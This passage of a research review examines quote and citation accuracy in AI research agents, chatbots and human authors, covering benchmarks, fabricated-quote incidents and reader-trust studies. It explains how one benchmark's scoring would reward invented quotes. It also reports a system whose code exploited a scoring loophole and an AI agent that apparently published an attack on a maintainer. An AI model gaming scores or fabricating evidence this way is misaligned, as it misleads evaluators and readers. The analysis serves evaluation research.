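| Original | 52.6 | 64.5% | 87.6% |
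| Copied snippets in place of notes | 52.4 | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 52.6 | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Supplying copied snippets tests the effect of source wording inside a working research agent, but it is not a quote requirement, because the orchestrator could still write every claim in its own words. The citations improved with no real loss of quality, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. The standard errors on recall are 3 to 4 points, so a 5-point gain could be chance. The 6.5-point gain in precision from the snippets is somewhat more certain. Adding one sentence of instructions raised recall as much as the snippets did.

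### A benchmark that accepts quotes without checking them

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of tests for AI agents that assist with scientific research. In one, agents write cited reports to answer 100 real questions about computer science. Many of the agents supply quotes from the papers they cite, and an LLM judge uses these quotes to decide whether the citations support the claims. Citation recall and citation precision each make up a quarter of the final score.

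Bragg and colleagues state that their citation measures do not check whether the cited papers are real or whether the quotes appear in them. They discarded quotes from systems that had no access to real literature and would probably have invented them, and they accepted the other systems' quotes without checking them.

A claim earns full marks for recall if the judge finds it fully supported and at least one supporting quote is present. It earns half marks if there is no supporting quote but the judge considers the paper's title sufficient. For precision, partial support is enough, and a citation without a quote again earns half marks. The table applies these rules to one claim with one citation, assuming that the judge uses the title only when the agent supplies no quote.

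| What the agent supplies | Recall | Precision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine quote that fully supports the claim | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Genuine quote that supports part of it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Genuine quote that does not support it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No quote, but a title that the judge accepts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Invented quote that fits the claim | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An agent loses a point by omitting a good quote, gains one by omitting an irrelevant quote, and sees no change by omitting a partly supporting one. An agent with no real evidence would therefore score higher by citing a paper with a promising title and quoting nothing than by quoting irrelevant text. It would score highest by inventing a quote, since an invented quote scores as much as a perfect genuine one. These incentives follow from the scoring rules, and there is no evidence that any tested agent exploited them. They would matter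 more if a developer used the score as a training reward, since that could lead to reward hacking.

The half marks avoid treating a paper whose text is missing like an irrelevant one. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, explain that an agent sometimes cannot obtain a paper's text, for example because of copyright. Two general language models in the benchmark also often returned only titles.

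Hwang and colleagues also compared the judge with human experts on the same claims. The judge and the experts agreed 69% of the time on recall and 75% on precision, and the judge was usually more lenient. The experts were told to consult the evidence in the report, so this comparison does not test whether the quotes were genuine either. A quote check would be fairly easy to add for papers in the benchmark's own searchable collection.

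### Tracing every claim to a record

Some research agents also run computer experiments and write papers about them, so their evidence includes code and results as well as publications. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, propose a standard for such papers called Chain-of-Evidence. It requires a recorded path from every claim to its source:

- A claim about earlier research needs a real publication whose content matches the description.
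- A number needs a recorded output, such as a line in an experiment's log.
- A description of a method needs code that does what the description says.
- A conclusion must follow from numbers and methods that meet these requirements.

Meng and colleagues at Google Cloud built ScientistOne to meet the standard. While planning a paper, the system tags each factual claim with the location of its evidence, and software checks that the evidence exists. After drafting, a verifier tests the claims again, and a final pass rewrites or removes those that fail. For a number, the tag works much like a quote, because software can compare the number in the sentence with the number in the log. For a claim about earlier research, a language model compares the sentence with the cited paper's abstract, without requiring exact words. The system deletes the tags from the finished paper.

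Meng and colleagues compared ScientistOne with four other systems on five computing problems. Each system wrote 15 papers, using the same underlying model.

| System | Invented references | Reported scores reproduced | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 0 of 337 | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 3 of 196 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
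| AI-Researcher | 21 of 222 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 42 of 201 | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |

The same team built ScientistOne, designed the audit and adapted the competing systems to the tasks. Human reviewers confirmed that every reference and score the audit flagged was a real failure, but the team did not measure how many problems the audit missed. It missed at least one in ScientistOne's favour, where the code for a ScientistOne paper exploited a loophole in the scoring program. Only one of five judge runs flagged the exploit, so it did not count as a violation. The reference count is also unclear, since the team's paper elsewhere reports an average of 55 bibliography entries per ScientistOne paper, or about 830 in total.

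An agent can apparently avoid inventing references without meeting the full standard. AI Scientist-v2 also had no invented references, because it too takes its references from search results. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher wrote their references from memory. AutoResearchClaw's three invented references were all the same entry, a real paper listed under the wrong title in a file that came with the software.

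The reference check tests only whether a publication exists, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a real paper can be cited for a claim it does not contain. ScientistOne's perfect record on references therefore cannot be compared with the 39% to 77% that commercial models scored on Onweller and colleagues' fact check.

The score check went further by rerunning each submitted solution and comparing the results. In four of AI Scientist-v2's seven failures, the paper had reported a score from a different version of the solution. One paper reported 25.39, but the chosen solution had scored 22.79. Because 25.39 was a real score in the system's files, a search would have found it. The same is true of most of the misplaced numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced.

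ScientistOne's own verifier matched 627 of 639 numerical claims to the log lines they cited, allowing a 5% difference. Most of the 12 mismatches were false alarms. Prose descriptions were harder to control. One of ScientistOne's 15 papers described a solver that used a language model to guide its search, but the submitted code never called one.

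## Incidents of fabricated quotes in journalism, books, research and court filings

Fabricated quotes have reached readers and judges mainly through people who used AI tools while writing their own work. The known cases mostly involve chatbots, so they are indirect evidence about research agents, but they help show what a verbatim quote requirement might have changed. That depends on whether anyone asked the model for exact words, whether the model had the source, and whether a string search would have found the error.

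### A paraphrase printed as a quotation

On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a popular Python plotting library. He had rejected code from an AI agent, which then apparently published an attack on him. The story attributed sentences to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. One, reproduced in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, included the claim that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace".

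Benj Edwards, one of the story's two reporters, took the blame in a statement published in full in Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*. He was working in bed with a fever, adding material from Shambaugh's latest post to a draft. He tried an experimental tool, built on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, to extract "relevant verbatim source material" for his outline. The tool would not process the post because it described harassment, which the content policy restricted. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which he mistook for a direct quote and did not check against the blog.

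Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, had guessed at a different cause. His blog blocks AI agents, so he supposed that the reporters had asked a chatbot for quotes and that it had made some up when it could not open the page. Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) attributes the quotes to an AI tool but does not explain how the tool produced them. If Edwards's first-hand account is right, lack of access was not the cause, because he had pasted the text into ChatGPT.

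The only tool Edwards asked for verbatim quotes returned nothing, and he then asked ChatGPT about the refusal. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how well models copy on request. It better illustrates how a requirement can get lost when one tool fails and its user switches to another, which could also happen inside a research agent made of several components.

A string search of the post, which was only a couple of pages long according to Aftermath, would have caught the invented sentences immediately. The search would have had to use the text that Edwards pasted, though, because a program that tried to fetch the live page might have run into Shambaugh's block.

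Ars Technica already required quotations to reflect what the source said and banned unlabelled AI-generated material. But Edwards did not check the quotes against the blog, and his co-author trusted that he had. Readers noticed the error, and the site withdrew the story the same day. It later fired Edwards, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

The New York Times made a similar mistake when it printed an AI-generated summary of Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quote from him, according to *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026). A good summary is easy to mistake for a quote because it sounds right to someone who knows the speaker's opinions.

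### Twenty-six bad quotes in a book about truth

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects what people believe, came out in May 2026. A week later, The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* reported more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotes in the sections its reporter had reviewed. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, counts 26 in total. The share of quotes affected can't be calculated from the book's more than 400 citations, because many of them have no quote attached.

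The quotes failed in different ways, and an exact search would not have treated them all alike.

| Attributed to | What was wrong | Result of an exact search |
|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, a technology journalist | She never said it | No match in anything she has written or said |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made* | The words are not in the book, and she rejects the ideas | No match |
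| Meredith Broussard's book *Artificial Unintelligence* | The words are hers, but from a 2023 radio interview | No match in the book, but a match in an accurate transcript of the interview |
| Lee McIntyre, a philosopher | The first part is accurate, but the second is not | A match for the first part only |

A looser check that searched the whole web for Broussard's quote would find her words and pass it, leaving the false reference to her book in place, whereas a search of only the book would flag the quote.

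Whether software would catch the invented part of the McIntyre quotation depends on how it handles fragments. The book quotes McIntyre's phrase "a form of ideological supremacy", continues in its own words, and then adds a second quotation, "not to misinform, but to displace truth as a societal value". A check that tests each fragment separately would flag the second one, which is invented, but a check that passes the whole quotation once any part matches would miss it.

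The New York Times reporter first asked about a quote from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Software can check such a quote only if the author supplies notes or a recording.

Rosenbaum says he used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language. He believes it "fixed" some quotes during 15 months of editing. If so, the model may have had only his manuscript, and a request to improve the prose would not have required it to preserve anyone's exact words. This explanation fits McIntyre's quote, which begins with genuine wording, better than Barrett's. Barrett told The New York Times that she would never say emotions "aren't just reactions to the truth", because in her view they are not reactions at all.

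The explanation also affects when a check should run. A quote that was accurate in the author's notes but became wrong later would have passed a check at the research stage, so only a check on the final text would catch the error.

The book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and editors and proofreaders challenged some of its citations. Rosenbaum recalls that the early AI errors, such as web addresses that led nowhere, false DOIs and quotes without a source, were easy to spot. Human editing evidently removed obvious errors like these but missed fluent quotes attributed to plausible names.

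For his article, Rosenbaum asked ChatGPT for OpenAI's position on truth and printed the reply, credited to "ChatGPT, OpenAI". The quote would presumably match the chat log, but a chatbot's answer is weak evidence of its developer's position. A quote check can confirm where words came from only if the author has named the right speaker.

### Interview quotes from Copilot

Researchers who study interviews often use thematic analysis, in which they look for recurring themes and illustrate each with quotes from participants. Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, tested whether Microsoft's Copilot could do this. In September 2024, they gave it the datasets from five health-related studies for which both the data and the analysis had been published.

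They then searched the data for every quote that Copilot returned, first in full, then by runs of three words and by key words. They called a quote modified if some words had changed but the message had not, and fabricated if they could find nothing similar. Averaged over the five datasets, 36.0% of the quotes were correct, 6.5% modified and 57.5% fabricated.

Copilot's fabrication rate varied widely across the five datasets. The published means imply a total of 58 quotes, of which 22 were correct. Fourteen of the correct quotes came from the one dataset for which Copilot fabricated nothing. For the other four, it fabricated 33 of 44 quotes. The team ran each prompt three times but assessed only the first output, so the results do not show how much the rate varies between runs.

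The paper's text gives different figures, 9.3% modified and 44.5% fabricated, but these are the standard deviations from its table, mistakenly reported as rates. A quote of the sentence containing 44.5% would pass a quote check but misstate the result.

Copilot was given the source, but the prompt did not require exact wording. It asked for a complete thematic analysis in 800 words and told Copilot to "provide quotes from participants to support each theme". Some of the datasets ran to more than 150 pages, and Copilot took most or all of its material from the first two or three pages. It may not have processed the rest. One fabricated quote begins "Workforce immigration is identified as an existential issue, especially for Scotland", which sounds much more like a summary than like someone speaking.

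A strict string search would have rejected all 36 modified and fabricated quotes, but it needs the complete data. Jowsey and colleagues also could not find some of the quotes that the original researchers had used in their own papers, partly because one team had published only 15 of its 54 interviews.

In *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, De Paoli (2025) replied that the procedure was at fault and that giving a model 20 or more interviews at once was bound to fail. He reanalysed one of the five datasets, on parents with traits of borderline personality disorder and the practitioners who work with them. He gave the model one interview at a time and asked only for codes (short labels for passages), each with a quote. He used later prompts to merge duplicate codes and group the resulting codes into themes.

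| | Jowsey and colleagues | De Paoli |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Copilot, September 2024 | GPT-4o, December 2025 |
| Datasets | Five | One of the same five |
| Text in each prompt | The whole dataset | One interview |
| Task in each prompt | The complete analysis | One step of the analysis |
| Did the prompt demand exact words? | No | No |
| Quotes checked | All 58 | 21 of 273 |
| Results on the shared dataset | 0 correct, 1 modified, 7 fabricated | 17 exact, 4 with words left out, 0 fabricated |

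The model had dropped words from four of the 21 quotes De Paoli sampled, though he reports tracing all 21 verbatim. In the example he prints, a practitioner complains that "there's never any childcare", mentions school holidays, calls this "a basic" and ends with "we need to be able to provide". The model joined the first and last parts into "there's never any childcare we need to be able to provide", without an ellipsis. De Paoli compares this to how researchers tighten quotes for publication. A strict quote check would reject the joined quote, and Jowsey and colleagues would presumably have called it modified. By that standard, 17 of the 21 quotes (81%) were verbatim.

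The sample is also small. If the procedure fabricated 13% of its quotes, a random sample of 21 would still contain no fabrications about one time in twenty. De Paoli acknowledges a margin of error of 20 percentage points. A string search could have checked all 273 quotes in seconds and shown whether any were fabricated.

Even so, the difference between seven fabrications in eight quotes and none in 21 is far too large to be chance. The cause is less clear, because De Paoli changed the model, the amount of text and the task all at once. His explanation that the first prompt overloaded Copilot is plausible, and it fits with Copilot's reliance on the opening pages. The comparison doesn't test a verbatim quote requirement, since neither prompt contained one. But it suggests that a model's failure to quote accurately from a large upload doesn't reliably predict how it will do with a single document.

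### A rule that courts already had

Lawyers had a duty to quote accurately long before chatbots existed. Court filings therefore give a rough idea of how well such a rule works when nobody checks the quotes before filing.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a leasing agent's appeal in a dispute over her pay and treatment, the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in her lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. Most of the cases they were attributed to were real. The brief quoted one decision, Heckert v. MacDonald, as condemning "frivolous litigation tactics", but neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in that decision.

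An exact search of the cited decisions would have caught all 21 fabricated quotes, but not the brief's other false claims, which had no quotation marks. For instance, the brief stated that the court in Peake v. Underwood had condemned filing a second motion without new facts, but that case is about sanctions for a different fault. A verbatim quote requirement would have forced the lawyer to find a supporting passage, and there was none. But a model could have attached a genuine sentence about sanctions from the decision, and a busy reader might have accepted it.

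The lawyer admitted relying on AI "to support citation of legal issues", as quoted in Proskauer's *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P* (2025). He had tried to verify the result. Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* recounts that the lawyer used ChatGPT to improve the brief and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok, which did not catch the fabrications. A model that reviews a quote without opening the case can only assess whether the words sound plausible, and invented legal quotes usually do. Searching the text of the decisions would have been simpler and far more reliable than using more chatbots.

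The defendants' lawyers seem to have learned of the fabrications only when the court demanded an explanation, which is one reason the judges did not order the lawyer to pay them anything. An opponent's failure to object is evidence that quotes are real only if the opponent has looked them up.

The court fined the lawyer $10,000 and reported him to the state bar. The judges rejected his arguments that the errors were isolated and that the law he relied on was sound. But Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who tracks such filings, told AFP that some lawyers still win despite the fabrications because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

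The duty to verify gave the court grounds for punishment but did not keep the quotes out of the brief. Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that lawyers keep filing invented cases despite ethics opinions, training courses and judges' orders on the use of AI. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* reports that one court has changed its rules to make filers verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", but this still leaves the checking to the person who failed to do it before.

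Giving the model real cases to work from helps but does not eliminate hallucinations. Varun Magesh and colleagues, in an article cited in the UNC Law Library post, found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%. Those rates cover all hallucinations, not just false quotes.

### Counting cases without a denominator

Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists court decisions about filings with AI-generated errors and records invented authorities, false quotes and misrepresented authorities separately. The entry for Mata v. Avianca, a well-known New York case from 2023, lists ten invented cases, one false quote and seven misrepresentations. Some false quotes are of legislation. According to the database, a man without a lawyer in AQ v. BW, a Canadian dispute from July 2025, relied on a made-up version of a section of the tribunal's own statute.

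The database had 1,600 examples from 35 countries in June 2026, according to AFP. By 12 October it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal software vendor. Both totals include every kind of error, not just false quotes. A researcher could count the false quotes using the database's downloadable file, but would first have to decide whether to count cases or individual quotes, because a single case can contain many. The two briefs in Noland, for example, contain well over 21.

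No count of this kind gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI and quoted correctly. The number of recorded cases is roughly a product of three things:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with fabricated material × share that a court notices and writes about

Between June and October, lawyers may have used AI more, the tools may have made more mistakes, or judges may have checked more carefully. Any of these could explain the increase, and the share of filings with fabrications could even have fallen over the same months. The share of fabrications that the database records is also well below 100%, since Charlotin states that it covers only court decisions, not all fake citations. If neither the judge nor the other side looks up a quote, or the parties settle first, there is no decision to record.

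The missing denominator also makes it hard to judge how well the duty to quote accurately works. The database includes lawyers who broke that duty, but not the possibly much larger number who looked up an AI-generated quote, found nothing and deleted it.

Incidents also overrepresent the errors that are easiest to prove. Shambaugh recognised at once that he had not written the sentences in Ars Technica, and Swisher could disown hers with a text message. Showing that a genuine quote supports only half of a claim, or that an author left out contrary evidence, requires an argument, and such errors seldom make the news. In the clinical and veterinary benchmarks, where researchers examined every quote, the stronger models produced far more insufficient quotes than fabricated ones. Cases reported in newspapers and court filings give the opposite impression, partly because of who notices errors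 and partly because many of these authors never asked a model to copy anything exactly.

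## How human authors misquote and how readers check

People also misrepresent their sources, and the most thorough measurements of how often they do so come from medicine. In that literature, a "quotation" is any statement that an author credits to a source, with or without quotation marks. A "quotation error" is a statement that the cited source does not support, so it corresponds to a failed support check rather than a fabricated or altered quote.

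### How often human authors get their sources wrong

*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies in which researchers looked up the references in medical papers. It estimated that 25.4% of references involved an error and 11.9% a major one, meaning that the source did not support the claim at all.

The oldest of those studies, from 1985, gives examples of a major and a minor error. In the major one, an author cited sources for the claim that immediate memory span stays intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but the sources never mentioned the syndrome. The minor error was another author's reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

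The figure of 25.4% is probably too high because the older studies divided errors by the number of sources rather than the number of statements. If a paper credits three statements to one source and gets one wrong, dividing by sources gives an error rate of 100%, while dividing by statements gives 33%. Mogull (2017) recalculated the published data by statement and got 14.5% (*Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*).

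Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, updated their own review to 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations. Where a study gave only the number of sources, they assumed 1.56 statements per source, the average in the studies that reported both. They found errors in 16.9% of quotations and major errors in 8.0%. The 28 older studies give 17.0% when counted the same way, so authors have not become more careful since 2015. The rate has not changed noticeably since the 1980s, although editors and researchers have repeatedly recommended remedies.

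The new estimate may be somewhat low. The studies that needed the adjustment averaged 12.7%, and the others averaged 21.5%. If some researchers checked only one statement per source, multiplying the number of sources by 1.56 would overcorrect. The studies also vary so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%.

In an earlier study by Baethge, only 5% of the wrong quotations were negligible, and 21% were highly important to the citing paper's message.

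Quotation errors are no less common in other fields. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two audits. One classified 81.2% of 3,347 citations in psychology journals as accurate. The other found errors in 25% of 250 citations in leading journals such as *Nature* and *Science*.

Research agents seem to do worse than human authors, though the comparison is rough. In the audit by Onweller and colleagues, 23% to 61% of the commercial models' citations failed the fact check, but that check was probably stricter than many of the medical audits. The share of citations that completely failed to support their claims was 8.0% in the medical audits and 10.6% to 15.9% for the models in *OpenBioRQ*, though those models were answering unsettled questions.

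The medical reviews also do not count claims that needed a reference but lacked one. They do not measure whether authors chose their sources selectively either, so the rate of cherry-picking by human authors could be much higher or lower than 16.9%.

### Which errors models can detect

Software that detects when a source does not support the claim it is cited for could help check the work of both people and research agents. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, sorted incorrect citations into nine categories and tested whether eight models could recognise them. Each model received a sentence with a citation, the relevant passage from the cited paper and definitions of all nine categories, and had to choose one of the categories or "correct".

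The dataset has 1,453 citations, mostly from papers on machine learning and language processing. The table gives the lowest and highest F1 scores among the eight models with step-by-step reasoning switched on. It leaves out the ninth category, "other", which had only 18 examples and which the models almost never identified.

| Category | What goes wrong | Citations | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Nothing | 504 | 0.78–0.86 |
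| No evidence | The passage contains nothing that supports the claim | 431 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Numeric error | 30% becomes 50% | 85 | 0.73–0.87 |
| Opposite | An effect becomes no effect | 92 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Entity error | The citation names the wrong model, place or disease | 116 | 0.39–0.55 |
| Tortured phrase | "Machine learning" becomes "device learning" | 47 | 0.26–0.82 |
| Over-generalisation | A finding about Twitter becomes one about all social media | 74 | 0.28–0.53 |
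| Over-specific | A general finding becomes a narrow one | 61 | 0.17–0.52 |
| Partial evidence | The passage supports only part of the claim | 25 | 0.19–0.43 |

The top score for partial evidence was lower than for any of the other seven categories. This matters for quote requirements because most of the shortfalls in the clinical benchmark were similar. However, a model that labels such a citation "over-specific" loses marks in this category even though it has detected a problem. The category also had only 25 examples, so its scores are imprecise.

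Liu and colleagues also report how well the same answers separate correct citations from incorrect ones, with average F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.97. Those scores conflict with the ones in the table. Merging the error categories does not change which citations a model called correct, so the F1 score for correct citations must stay between 0.78 and 0.86. Even if the score for incorrect citations were perfect, the average of the two could not exceed 0.93, and every model's published average is higher than the maximum possible for that model. The category scores are safer to rely on because they agree with the paper's overall results for the ten-way task.

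Some of the models' mistakes came from leniency. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read a passage that reported 1,593 annotations in one dataset and 1,315 in another, correctly calculated the difference as 278, and then accepted a citation that said 300 as "a reasonable approximation". Many human readers would agree. Qwen-3.6-Plus identified "device learning" but dismissed it as a typo. How strict to be is partly a matter of taste, and the two annotators agreed only moderately well when they relabelled a sample of each other's work (an agreement score of 0.634).

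The annotators had written many of the errors themselves by distorting correct citations, so the mixture does not reflect what authors do. Liu and colleagues did find real examples for eight of the nine categories. One study had counted the focus groups used in 220 published papers and reported a median of five, without recommending any number. Other researchers cited the median as a recommendation. The study's authors later checked papers that had cited them and found this mistake in about half. A verbatim quote requirement might not have prevented it, since the median is a real figure that an author could quote. The requirement would have worked better in another real case, in which a fault in the system that links identifiers to papers led thousands of unrelated studies to cite a paper about moth pheromones. One of those studies was about organic electronics, and no sentence in the moth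 paper could pass for evidence on that subject.

### Real citations are harder than test claims

Huang's team tested detection on errors that authors had actually made, and the results were much worse. They used two datasets:

- **SciFact.** This has 1,182 scientific claims, each reduced to a single checkable statement and paired with the abstract of a paper.
- **Journal citations.** These are 222 citations from the audit of leading journals, in the authors' original wording.

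A model had to decide whether the paper supported the statement, contradicted it or did not provide enough information. The team compared existing language models with two smaller ones that they trained for the task. The best model had an average F1 score of 87.4% on SciFact but only 50.7% on the journal citations, where it scored 85.7% on supported statements and 23.7% on the class that contained the errors.

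Huang and colleagues conclude that training large language models improves detection, and it did for the models they trained. But SciBERT, a much smaller and older type of model, did slightly better than all of them on the journal citations, averaging 53.2%.

Part of the difficulty comes from the labels. The original audit distinguished partly supported citations from unsupported ones, but Huang and colleagues merged both into "contradict", a label that poorly fits a paper supporting half of a sentence. The models also usually received only the abstract, or the abstract and ten sentences from the paper. Missing text doesn't fully explain the difficulty, because giving one model the complete paper lowered its score from 38.1% to 35.1%. All the language models dated from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

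The gap between the two datasets suggests that a research agent's support check may fail on the long sentences of a real report even if it works on simple, single claims. Those long sentences often contain several claims and depend on the sentences around them. Splitting the report into simple claims first, as some of the benchmarks do, should narrow the gap.

### How often readers check

Software misses many errors, and readers may not look for them at all. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which were at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. The citations were links without quotes, and some groups received random links that belonged to other people's questions.

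| Citations per answer | Average trust |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

One citation raised trust by about a third of a point, and four more added almost nothing. The statistical test treated all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so the result is less certain than the paper suggests.

Participants checked citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.8%. This figure exaggerates how much they read, because "checking" meant moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address. If 17 of the 100 citations in a report were bad, a reader who looked at ten at random would come across fewer than two of the bad ones on average.

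People who checked gave lower ratings. Checking may have made them more sceptical, or sceptical people may have been more likely to check, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Finding a random link did not noticeably lower anyone's trust in the chatbot's later answers.

Ding and colleagues state that even random citations increased trust, but their figures support this only weakly. Citations added 0.39 points to trust and making them random took away 0.27, which leaves a gain of 0.13 points over no citations that could be due to chance.

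### Trust in bad references

A larger experiment gives firmer evidence that bad references raise trust. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions about policy and public problems. Some participants saw answers with reference links, which were either valid or unusable (broken or invented), and others saw answers without links. The experiment did not test quotes.

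Invalid links raised trust in the answer and willingness to share it as much as valid links did. The effect on trust was stronger among people without a college degree. It also varied by subject and was statistically significant for three of the nine questions.

Participants who received links also clicked more and spent longer on the answers than those who received none. So links increased both checking and trust, but the extra checking did not make people trust the invalid references less. Neither this experiment nor the one by Ding's team shows that readers believed false answers. The bad links accompanied the same kinds of answers as the good ones, so a reader might reasonably have trusted an answer for its content.

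Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting that showed how confident the AI system was in each part of an answer. The highlighting lowered trust in the whole answer, even when it marked some passages as highly certain. Flagging the poorly supported claims in a report may therefore make readers lose confidence in the well-supported ones too.

In everyday use, people similarly tended to prefer answers with more citations. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who had asked a question and chosen the better of two answers from unnamed AI search systems. For around 800 conversations, a language model read the cited pages and judged whether each one supported the claim it was cited for.

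In the study's statistical model, one step up on a feature's normalised scale multiplies an answer's odds of winning by e^β, where β is the feature's coefficient. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, so they multiplied the odds by 1.33 and 1.31. Voters apparently gave irrelevant citations almost as much credit as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

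Miroyan and colleagues note that these are correlations. Longer answers, which have room for more citations, also won more often, and the votes concern links, not quotes. But a developer who trained a model on such votes would reward it for irrelevant citations, much as Naboulsi's simple preference model favoured answers with more references.

### Putting the source's words beside the claim

A visible quote makes checking easier, but it might also discourage readers from checking, because words in quotation marks look like proof. Rosenbaum's editors caught broken web addresses in his book but missed invented quotes that read fluently.

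In *Enhancing clinicians’ trust in large language models via transparent source attribution*, Carl, Hetz and colleagues (2026) studied something close to visible quotes. Thirty urologists used ten cancer cases to compare ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that searched medical guidelines and showed a preview of the source text with each reference.

| | UroBot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 73% | 50% |
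| Source attribution | 74% | 30% |
| Verifiability of sources | 84% | 35% |

The urologists also preferred UroBot for trust, but the systems differed in more than the previews. UroBot had the guidelines to work from and cited the exact subsection and page, while 28% of ChatGPT's citations were non-existent or outdated and 83% lacked a specific section. UroBot might have scored nearly as well with the same references and no previews. The last two rows also reflect how the urologists assessed the sources, not how long they took to check a recommendation or how many errors they caught.

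The debate experiments come closer to measuring how quotes affect accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' study, a single consultant's arguments and verified quotes raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 78%, even though the consultant defended the wrong answer in half the cases. But these judges paid unusually close attention because their whole task was to decide whom to believe, while someone skimming a long report may spend only a second or two on each quote.

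Even for a careful reader, a quote exposes some kinds of error better than others. The reader can see the mismatch if the source gives 30% and the report gives 50%, or if the source reports an effect and the report denies it. Over-generalisation is visible only if the quote includes the words that limit the finding, such as "on Twitter". Added details and words taken out of context, like "ending fines emptied the shelves" in the library example, are harder to spot because nothing in the quote contradicts the claim.
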